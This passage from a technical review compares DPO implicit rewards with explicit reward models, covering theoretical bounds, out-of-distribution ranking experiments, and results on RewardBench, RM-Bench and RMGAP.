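Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds without assuming sparsity. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the logarithm of the policy's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. They ask how far the trained policy's average true reward falls below the best possible. Both methods lose something to the KL penalty. The rest of the loss, without constants and factors for how well the data cover the features, is on the order of

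RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

These are minimax bounds: they describe the worst case, and no analysis of the same setting could improve their order. The DPO bound falls faster as n grows, but it starts higher when β is small. With 100 features on each side and β = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Preference pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

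True rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. When both approaches use d features, the bounds cross at n = d/β². With d = 100, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the crossing from 10,000 preference pairs to a million.

Raising β reduces the DPO term but holds the policy closer to the reference model. The best compromise is a β on the order of √(d_P / n), which gives DPO a bound of √(d_P / n). With β tuned, the method with fewer features to learn has the better bound. Nika and colleagues expect RLHF to have fewer features to learn in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They also point out that language models usually have more features than preference pairs, which favours RLHF, although their DPO bound holds only when n is large enough.

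If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding error shrinks as n grows if β falls in proportion to 1/√n. This agrees with the table by Shi and colleagues, where DPO does better when only the reward class is misspecified.

Dropping the assumption of exact optimisation makes less difference. In this linear setting, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps for both methods. The guaranteed rate for DPO is slower when β is small. At β = 0.1, DPO needs about ten times as many steps as fitting the explicit reward to get the same guarantee.

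### A reference model that favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add a condition on the reference model. Define a model's log-ratio for a pair as log(probability of chosen / probability of rejected). It is positive if the model is more likely to write the chosen response. For the best policy under the RLHF objective,

log-ratio of best policy = log-ratio of reference model + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

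In the earlier pair, the long chosen response has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model and the short rejected one has −20, so the reference model's log-ratio is −40. If the true reward difference is 2 and β = 0.1, the best policy has a log-ratio of −40 + 20 = −20, so it is still far more likely to write the rejected response. The chosen response would become more likely only if the reward difference exceeded 4.

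Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. When that assumption fails, they argue, DPO and RLHF have different objectives. They predict that DPO can then get stuck at policies that still give the rejected response the higher probability, though by a smaller margin than the reference model does. At these policies, the loss is already falling and the gradient is getting weaker.

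This can happen, but it doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF. When preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the policy is unrestricted, the DPO loss is lowest exactly where the formula above holds, whether the log-ratio is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the rejected response in such cases, and they regard this as the correct balance between reward and penalty. They have identified a limit of the objective that the two methods share. Neither method guarantees that the policy will favour the chosen response if the reference model starts too far from favouring it.

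Their repair, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus for a higher log-ratio to that objective. In the loss, the bonus becomes a margin that the reward difference has to exceed. The margin is proportional to 1/reference(chosen) + 1/reference(rejected), so it is larger for improbable responses. For a response with a log-probability of −45, the inverse is about 3 × 10¹⁹, so the constant multiplying the sum has to be extremely small. A second version requires a minimum log-ratio and computes the margin from the reference model's log-ratio. In the example, that margin would be a little over 4, enough to make the policy favour the chosen response.

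Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, while the same model trained with DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, the length-corrected win rates were 26.57% for CPO and 25.09% for DPO. These are modest gains in the quality of the policy's answers, and they don't measure how well its implicit reward ranks other models' responses.

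### Better policies and better rankings

Razin and colleagues distinguish comparing DPO with RLHF from comparing implicit with explicit rewards. An RLHF policy depends on both the reward model and how well reinforcement learning optimises it, while ranking accuracy depends only on the reward.

In the pair with log-probabilities of −60 and −20, the implicit reward can rank the chosen response first even though the policy remains far more likely to write the rejected one. The failure that Yang and colleagues describe therefore can't lower ranking accuracy on the pairs where it occurs.

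In the three-response example, however, DPO gets both wrong, ranking A above B and making the better response less likely. The table by Shi and colleagues also has consequences for ranking when only one class contains the truth. With unlimited data that cover every response, the reward from that class is exact and ranks every pair correctly. The reward from the other class must get some reward differences wrong, but it may still rank every pair correctly.

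Experiments on policies are harder to interpret. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested policies trained on Reddit summaries by having them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward. This suggests that the DPO policy coped better with unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show that the implicit reward ranked news summaries better, because the other policy's weaker result could have come from its reward model or from the reinforcement learning.

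## How much accuracy do implicit rewards lose on unfamiliar data?

On unfamiliar data, the ranking accuracy of implicit rewards is about 3 percentage points lower than that of explicit reward models, according to the first systematic comparison. In that 2024 study, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same preference pairs. They used language models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 or 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

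### Datasets and training

Lin and colleagues started from instruction-following versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. From each, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, using three random seeds throughout.

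| Dataset | Content | Who judged the responses | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Instructions from many sources, answered by several language models | GPT-4 | 340,000 | Training and testing |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' conversations with two competing models | People | 22,000 | Training and testing |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with Claude | People | 115,000 | Training and testing |
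| Nectar | Prompts from several public datasets, answered by five models | GPT-4 | 365,000 | Testing |
| WebGPT | Questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | People | 13,000 | Testing |
| Summarisation | Summaries, mainly of Reddit posts | People | 92,000 | Testing |

Testing a model on a different dataset changes several things at once. A model trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on UltraFeedback gets new prompts, responses from other language models, and judgements from GPT-4 instead of people. But Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so a model trained on either may have already seen some of Nectar's prompts.

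### Level on familiar data, behind elsewhere

The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three seeds. The out-of-distribution columns also average over the five other datasets.

| Language model | Training data | In-distribution: implicit | In-distribution: explicit | Out-of-distribution: implicit | Out-of-distribution: explicit | Explicit lead out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
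| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 2.0 |
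| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 2.8 |

Across the nine rows, the two approaches are about equally accurate on familiar data, averaging 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit model. On unfamiliar data, the implicit reward averages 63.5% and the explicit model 66.3%, with the explicit model ahead in every row. This 2.8-point difference is consistent with the mean loss of 3% that Lin and colleagues report.

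The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52.4% of in-distribution comparisons and 95.2% of out-of-distribution ones. These percentages match 11 and 20 wins out of 21, but three models, three training datasets and three seeds would make 27 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 5, so the 95.2% is evidence of a consistent lead but not of a large one.

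The explicit models' 2.8-point lead means 28 fewer mistakes per 1,000 pairs. They beat guessing by 16.3 points, while the implicit rewards beat it by 13.5, about a sixth less.

Both approaches lose much more accuracy than this when the dataset changes. The explicit models lose about 10 points and the implicit rewards about 13. Some of this drop may occur only because annotators disagree more on the new test sets. The gap between the two approaches is easier to interpret, since both are tested on the same pairs.

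Variation across seeds casts real doubt on the explicit model's lead in only one of the nine rows, Gemma-7B trained on Arena. The lead there is 1.0 point, while the standard deviations across seeds are 1.4 points for the implicit reward and 3.1 for the explicit model. In the other eight rows, the lead is larger than both standard deviations.

In the most striking case, Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward beats the explicit model by 75.3% to 71.7% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but trails it by 66.3% to 68.3% on the other five datasets. Its accuracy falls by 9.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the explicit model. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B trained on Arena follow the same pattern, with the implicit reward about 2 points ahead on familiar data and 1 to 2 points behind elsewhere. Held-out accuracy on the training dataset is therefore a poor way to choose between the two approaches if the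 reward model will score other data.

When Gemma is trained on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit reward is already less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on familiar data, and unfamiliar data adds little or nothing to the gap. With Gemma-2B, the implicit reward trails by 2.7 points on familiar data and 3.6 on unfamiliar data. With Gemma-7B, it trails by 2.6 points on familiar data and 1.3 on unfamiliar data.

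The lead also varies with the training data, averaging 3.8 points after training on HH-RLHF, 2.6 after UltraFeedback and 2.0 after Arena. Arena is by far the smallest dataset, so the small lead there is weak evidence against the theory by Shi and colleagues, in which explicit rewards have their greatest advantage when preference pairs are scarce. The evidence is weak because the datasets differ in much more than size.

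### Changing the prompts or the responses

Lin and colleagues also ran two more controlled tests, using only Gemma-2B. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of people had judged both sets, so the standard of judgement stayed the same. But the summaries changed along with the texts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompts.

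To test response shift, the researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but replaced the responses. One new set came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the other from a Llama-3-8B model after iterative DPO, in which developers repeatedly generate new responses, label them with a reward model and train on the resulting pairs. The second set resembles the responses a reward model scores late in RLHF. GPT-4 chose between the new responses using the same procedure that produced the original labels.

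The explicit reward model did better in both tests. Lin and colleagues report these results only in a bar chart, without exact values, so it is hard to say which shift lowered accuracy more. The response-shift result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma-2B's implicit reward was already 2.7 points behind on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. It could trail on the new responses even if they were no harder for it to judge.

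*Direct Preference Optimization* found that the DPO policy summarised news articles better than the policy trained by reinforcement learning. If implicit rewards rank news summaries less accurately, a better reward probably doesn't explain the DPO policy's success. This is an inference rather than a direct test, because the two papers used different language models.

### Where the implicit reward did better

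Averages over five datasets hide some exceptions, but Lin and colleagues also report accuracy on each test dataset for Gemma-2B. The table shows the explicit model's lead in points, with in-distribution results in brackets. A negative number means the implicit reward did better.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summarisation | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −1.0 | (1.3) |
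| HH-RLHF | 3.8 | (−0.3) | −0.1 | −1.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| UltraFeedback | (3.5) | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The explicit model is more accurate in 11 of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons. After training on Arena, the implicit reward is slightly more accurate on UltraFeedback (67.0% against 66.2%) and Nectar (68.8% against 67.8%). Lin and colleagues note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets. They contrast this with the large losses after training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar or Arena. They describe these shifts as heavy because both the prompts and the responses change.

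The implicit reward doesn't simply do well on mild shifts and badly on heavy ones. The largest of its four leads, 1.3 points, comes after training on conversations with Claude and testing on summaries, which is a heavy shift. But both models are close to chance there, with 56.5% and 55.2%, so the lead may mean little.

The separate results also give smaller gaps than the main table. Averaged over the five unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model's lead is 0.8 points after training on Arena, 2.4 after HH-RLHF and 3.1 after UltraFeedback, compared with 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6 in the main table for the same language model. Reweighting the test datasets can't reconcile the Arena figures, so the two tables probably come from different training runs. The size of the gap for Gemma-2B is therefore less certain than the main table's small standard deviations suggest.

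The other exceptions are in results on RewardBench, the benchmark built from pairs with a checkable reason for the preference. These are again for Gemma-2B, in per cent:

| Training data | Reward | Chat, easy | Chat, hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
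| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |

The explicit model's average accuracy is 6.9 points higher than the implicit reward's after training on HH-RLHF, and 5.7 points higher after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues report a maximum loss of 7%, and the 6.9-point gap is the closest figure they print, since no gap in their main table exceeds 4.9 points. After training on Arena, the implicit reward's average is 3.8 points higher, which they call surprising.

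After training on Arena data, the implicit reward has its largest lead in RewardBench's Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. It scores 73.6% there, compared with 62.0% for the explicit model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Arena result may come from RewardBench having two chat categories, but the lead in Reasoning means that can't be the main reason. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model leads by 11.2 points in Reasoning. None of the three training datasets is mainly about reasoning, and Lin and colleagues say the question needs further study.

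These figures are tentative because they come from one small language model and small test sets, and have no standard deviations. All six models score below 50% on the hard chat pairs, which means they rate the wrong response higher more often than the right one. Neither approach is therefore useful for that category, even if one scores higher than the other.

### How fair was the comparison?

Before the main experiment, Lin and colleagues searched for good training settings with Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback. They tried three learning rates and one to three passes over the data for both explicit reward models and DPO, and three values of β for DPO. They kept the settings with the best in-distribution accuracy and used them for every language model and dataset. These settings included one pass for the explicit models and two for DPO.

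The difference in passes doesn't explain why the implicit reward did worse on UltraFeedback in the search. For Gemma-7B, the published results cover four combinations of passes and learning rate for both approaches, and the explicit model is ahead in all four, by 0.7 to 3.0 points depending on the combination and β. Its published results also vary less across settings, ranging from 80.0% to 81.4%, compared with 78.1% to 80.5% for DPO.

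All of these figures are for familiar data. A second pass could help a model on its own dataset while making it rely more on that dataset's peculiarities. That would produce the pattern in the rows where the implicit reward leads in-distribution and trails elsewhere. For Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, training DPO for only one pass would have lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.5 points. Its effect on unfamiliar data is unknown, because Lin and colleagues report out-of-distribution results only for the chosen settings. This is the most important gap in the design, and it would be easy to fill. Two passes of DPO took about twice as long as one pass of explicit training, which needed about 12 GPU-hours for a 2B model and 36 for a 7B model.

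Settings that suit UltraFeedback may also be wrong for the other datasets. On HH-RLHF, moving from Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B raised the implicit reward's in-distribution accuracy from 70.8% to 75.3%, but the explicit model's only from 70.8% to 71.7%. The explicit model's small gain may be due to a poor learning rate or too little training. With better settings it might have matched the implicit reward on familiar data, but these results can't show how its lead on unfamiliar data would have changed.

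Choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy is realistic, since developers rarely have labels for the unfamiliar data their reward model will have to score. The experiment is best read as comparing what a developer would get from each approach after ordinary tuning. It doesn't establish how well either could generalise with the best possible settings.

The gap may also be different in larger models. Within the Gemma family, the explicit model's average lead falls from 3.7 points at 2B to 1.4 at 7B. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well, which would give implicit rewards more to gain from size. But Mistral-7B has an average gap of 3.2 points, close to that of the 2B Gemma. Two sizes from one family aren't enough to predict whether the gap would close in a model with hundreds of billions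 of parameters.

Lin and colleagues couldn't control which text the language models were pretrained on, because that data isn't public. "Unfamiliar" therefore means absent from the preference training, and similar text may well have appeared in pretraining. Their data are also in English, and they recommend further work on code and reasoning. They still conclude that developers should consider a separate explicit reward model for iterative DPO, and their small experiment with Gemma-2B supports this.

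### Tests on newer models

No later study appears to have repeated the whole experiment with the same datasets on newer language models. The closest is a 2025 comparison by Razin and colleagues, who used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They present their results as support for the earlier finding, but the two papers share an author, Yong Lin, so this support isn't fully independent.

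Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but used only 2,000 preference pairs for training and 200 for testing. Even on familiar data, the implicit reward averaged 64.6% accuracy, against 75.2% for the explicit models. In the 2024 experiment, which used far more training data, the largest in-distribution gap on UltraFeedback was 3.5 points. Razin and colleagues' gap may be larger because implicit rewards need more preference pairs to learn equally well, as Shi and colleagues predict, but the two experiments also used different language models and training procedures.

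Razin and colleagues also found the same pattern with other learning rates and values of β, which answers part of the objection about training settings. In these newer results, implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the explicit models or better on mathematics and code, whereas Gemma-2B's implicit reward, trained on the same dataset, had earlier trailed by 11.2 points in RewardBench's Reasoning category. The newer results therefore don't confirm that implicit rewards do worse on every kind of unfamiliar data.

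Zhou and Li (2026) provide a less controlled comparison in *RMGAP*, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to requests for different styles. The published Tülu 3 8B reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the DPO model from the same family ranked 55.4% correctly. Zhou and Li didn't train either model, so they couldn't match the two models' data or settings.

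## Why do public benchmarks disagree about which ranks better?

Three benchmarks include results for both published explicit reward models and published DPO models. On RewardBench (2024), DPO models did well on newly built tests but scored close to chance on older preference data. On RM-Bench (2024), DPO models beat explicit models trained on the same data. On RMGAP (2026), an explicit model beat the DPO model from the same family by 7 points.

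The published models on a leaderboard usually differ in their training data and starting point, both of which Razin and colleagues held fixed. The benchmarks also differ in their criteria for the right response.

### RewardBench: strong on new tests, near chance on old ones

RewardBench has four new sections and one made from older data. Many pairs in the Chat section compare a strong model's answer with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard contains trick questions, Safety tests when a model should refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The fifth section averages accuracy over four test sets: two from Anthropic, OpenAI's summaries, and Stanford Human Preferences.

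The table shows some of the highest-scoring models, in per cent. The average covers only the new sections.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | Explicit | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 74.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 75.3 |
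| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 81.0 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | Implicit | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 53.5 |

The two kinds of model have similar scores on some of the new sections, although Tülu 2 needed 70 billion parameters to come close to a 7B explicit model. But their scores don't overlap on the older test sets, where every DPO model in the paper's top 20 scored between 48% and 56% and the leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. The older section has half the weight of each new one in the final score. Without it, StableLM would have risen from eighth place to sixth, still behind five explicit models.

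Training on data similar to the test sets explains part of this gap. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) notes that test sets of this kind were typically validation splits of popular training sets, so the surest way to score well was to overfit to the matching training data. Lambert and colleagues name two classifiers that trained on the matching data and scored well, UltraRM-13b and PairRM. But the Starling models did not train on that data, and Starling-RM-34B still reached 71.4%.

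Whether the reward is explicit or implicit probably explains little of the disagreement. When Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2B, the explicit model led by less than 2 points on both HH-RLHF and summaries. RewardBench's older section draws on both datasets, yet the gap there is around 20 points. The comparison used only one small language model, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that training data may explain much of the larger gap.

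Two versions of Zephyr show how much training data can affect a benchmark score. Both are DPO models trained on UltraFeedback, and they differ only in how the developers filtered the dataset. Zephyr-7B-alpha scored 74.3% on Safety and Zephyr-7B-beta scored 61.0%, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the filtering removing refusals. This 13-point difference, with the method held fixed, is larger than most of the gaps between explicit and implicit models on the new sections.

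Some DPO models did very well on one kind of trick question, in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different prompt. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of these pairs correctly and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct 80.6%, compared with 67.9% for the classifier ArmoRM, the best model on the whole benchmark, and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B. But Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 57.3% on the ordinary Chat section, where most models exceed 90%. A benchmark with a different mix of sections would have ranked the models differently.

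### RM-Bench: separating correctness from style

When a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one writes the rejected response, a reward model can identify the chosen response by its style alone. In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write both responses in most pairs. For chat, they prompted it to insert a factual error into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. Only the harmful responses in the safety section came from another model, because GPT-4o would have refused to write them.

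They then produced three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
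| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response is the more elaborate one in the easy comparisons and the less elaborate one in the hard comparisons. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate response would therefore score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

One prompt in the benchmark concerns Schrödinger's cat. The explicit model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct answer that mentioned quantum superposition and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its reward to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

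In the overall table, thirteen classifiers (explicit reward models) rank above the highest-ranked DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. The best classifier averages 70.1%, and SOLAR averages 64.8%. These models differ in training data, as they do on RewardBench, so Liu, Yao and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison.

### The same data, with and without the reference model

This comparison uses Tülu 2.5, a series with both classifiers and DPO models trained on the same preference datasets. Each DPO model is scored twice, once with the usual implicit reward and once without the reference model, using only the log-probability that the policy gives to the response. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

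| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit without the reference model | Implicit lead over explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 2.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 3.0 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 5.3 |

The implicit reward scores higher than the explicit model on all four datasets, by 3.8 points on average. Without the reference model, the implicit reward scores lower on all four and averages 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

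This is the best benchmark evidence in favour of implicit rewards, because the training data match. But the researchers used finished models, so they couldn't tune the two methods separately, as Lin and colleagues did. All four pairs also come from a single series of 13-billion-parameter models. The four domains count equally in the average, and chat has only 129 prompts, so a 2-point lead on a single dataset could be chance, though four leads in the same direction are more convincing.

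The models in this comparison are also weak. The best of the four classifiers is 10 points behind the best published one, and even the DPO models would rank below most of the leading classifiers. DPO produced better reward models from these four datasets, but it might not do so from data good enough to train a leading reward model.

Liu, Yao and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the reference model, and cite the fall in accuracy without it. But accuracy would fall whether or not they are right, because removing the reference model leaves only the policy's log-probability, which DPO was never meant to turn into a reward on its own.

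Scoring by total log-probability strongly favours short responses. In the chat section, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a detailed wrong one 406. If each token has a log-probability of about −0.5, the totals are −20 and −203, so the concise answer scores far higher, and it would do so even if it were the wrong one. A score that always preferred the shorter response would get 0% on the easy comparisons, 100% on the hard ones and around 50% on the rest if lengths were otherwise uninformative. RM-Bench averages those three accuracies, which would give about 50%. The observed average of 50.1% fits this explanation, but the explanation is inferred from the formula and the response lengths, and random guessing would also average about 50%.

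*Reward Auditor* (2025), a later method for finding weaknesses in reward models, also sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable, which has the same effect. A low score produced this way is weak evidence against implicit rewards.

Several experiments could test the reference-model explanation properly:

- Break down the results for the Tülu 2.5 pairs by difficulty. If comparing with a reference model cancels the pull of length and formatting, the implicit reward's lead should be largest on the hard comparisons and small where both responses have the same style.
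- Subtract a multiple of the reference model's log-probability from the explicit model's score, choosing the multiple on separate data. If the reference model supplies the advantage, this should close much of the gap.
- Score the same DPO policy against other reference models of similar quality. This would show whether any reasonable baseline helps or only the one used in training.

The first of these requires no new training.

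### RMGAP: the right answer depends on the request

RewardBench and RM-Bench assume that one response is better for everyone. RMGAP drops this assumption. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each ordinary prompt, in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then used another model call to write a tailored prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the most suitable of the four.

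In one example, the four responses all define armed robbery. One is terse and formal, written for a prompt from someone preparing documents for a criminal case. Another is long and casual, written for a prompt that asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each tailored prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether a reward model gives the same ranking when the request is reworded. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts.

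In RMGAP, each response is the right answer to its own prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the formal definition above the casual one will be right for the lawyer and wrong for the workshop organiser. Over the whole benchmark, such a model would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time, however well it judges general writing quality. RMGAP therefore measures how well a reward adjusts to the prompt.

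The explicit Tülu 3 8B model leads in every domain. The first five rows show accuracy on pairs, and the last row shows how often the model picked the right response out of four.

| | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 65.1 | 56.4 | 8.7 |
| Writing | 62.4 | 56.0 | 6.4 |
| Reasoning | 59.2 | 54.1 | 5.2 |
| Safety | 63.9 | 55.0 | 8.9 |
| Average | 62.7 | 55.4 | 7.3 |
| Best of four, average | 39.3 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

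On pairs, the DPO model scores 5.4 points above chance and the explicit model scores 12.7 points above chance. The other DPO model in the benchmark, Zephyr-7B-beta, does slightly worse, at 54.5%. Only two of the 24 configurations are DPO models, so RMGAP provides one comparison within a family and little evidence about DPO models in general.

Zhou and Li state that the explicit Tülu model also beats its DPO counterpart on ranking consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a request. The full results give little support for a general advantage for explicit models. The two DPO models score 58.8% and 55.9%. Of the eight explicit models, only one scores above both and four score below both. The most accurate explicit model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 58.0%. Any lead the explicit Tülu model has over its DPO counterpart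 is at most 4.5 points.

High consistency isn't always a merit. A reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, because rewording the prompt wouldn't change its rankings. The DPO models' rankings are fairly stable but their accuracy is close to 50%, as one would expect if their rewards depended mostly on the response and only a little on the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could pair each response with unrelated prompts and measure how much its ranking changes.

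Some scores may also reflect faulty code. RM-Mistral-7B ranked 79.3% correctly overall on RewardBench and 63.5% on RM-Bench, but 50.0% on RMGAP. Its scores may not take requests about style into account, but a fault in how it was run would look the same. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one such fault, where the software cut off long texts without restoring the token that marks the end. Explicit models usually compute their reward at that token, whereas an implicit reward would lose only one term of its sum, so such errors should affect explicit models more severely.

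### What could explain the disagreement?

The comparisons differ in at least four ways that could matter.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench, Tülu 2.5 | RMGAP, Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference data for both kinds | No | Yes | Not controlled |
| Same model family | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who wrote the test responses | Many different models, often a strong one against a weak one | Mostly GPT-4o on both sides | Seven recent models |
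| Role of style | Not controlled | Varied independently of correctness | Determines the right answer |
| More accurate kind | Explicit, mainly on older test sets | Implicit | Explicit |

Matching the training data can't fully explain the disagreement, although it is the most obvious explanation. The only public benchmark comparison that matches the data favours the implicit reward, but Lin and colleagues also matched the data, and their explicit models were more accurate on unfamiliar data in all nine averages. The conflict must therefore come partly from the test, the training sets or the language models.

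The choice of training set looks important. On RM-Bench, the implicit reward's lead is largest after training on Chatbot Arena and smallest after training on HH-RLHF. On RewardBench, Lin and colleagues' implicit reward was ahead after training on Arena and well behind after training on HH-RLHF. The two groups used different language models and benchmarks, but both found Arena more favourable to implicit rewards. The reason is unknown, and two datasets are too few to tell whether it is the prompts, the annotators or the models that wrote the responses.

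The age of the training data may also matter. The four datasets in the RM-Bench comparison date from 2023 or earlier, when the models writing the responses were much weaker than GPT-4o. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise signs of a weak model, such as short or clumsy answers, which wouldn't help when GPT-4o wrote both responses. An implicit reward might depend less on these signs, but it could still learn them because it trains on the same pairs. Training both kinds of model on older and newer responses to the same prompts would separate the effect of age from other differences between datasets.

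Sensitivity to style might explain why RM-Bench and RMGAP disagree, though it is doubtful that this explanation holds for all DPO models. If implicit rewards respond less to style than explicit ones, they should do better on RM-Bench, where style is a distraction, and worse on RMGAP, where style is what the user asked for. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct fits this explanation: it scores 57.5% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones, so it does not favour elaborate writing. But Tülu 2 DPO 13B scores 86.9% and 37.7%, a bias towards elaborate responses about as strong as that of many classifiers. Breaking down the matched Tülu 2.5 pairs' results by difficulty would be a much better test than comparing these two models, whose training differed in many ways.

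Length alone is a less likely explanation. On RMGAP, the most concise responses average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117, so small per-token changes in the implicit reward could add up and outweigh the effect of the prompt. But lengths in RM-Bench's chat section vary tenfold, and the implicit reward still scored higher on the benchmark as a whole.

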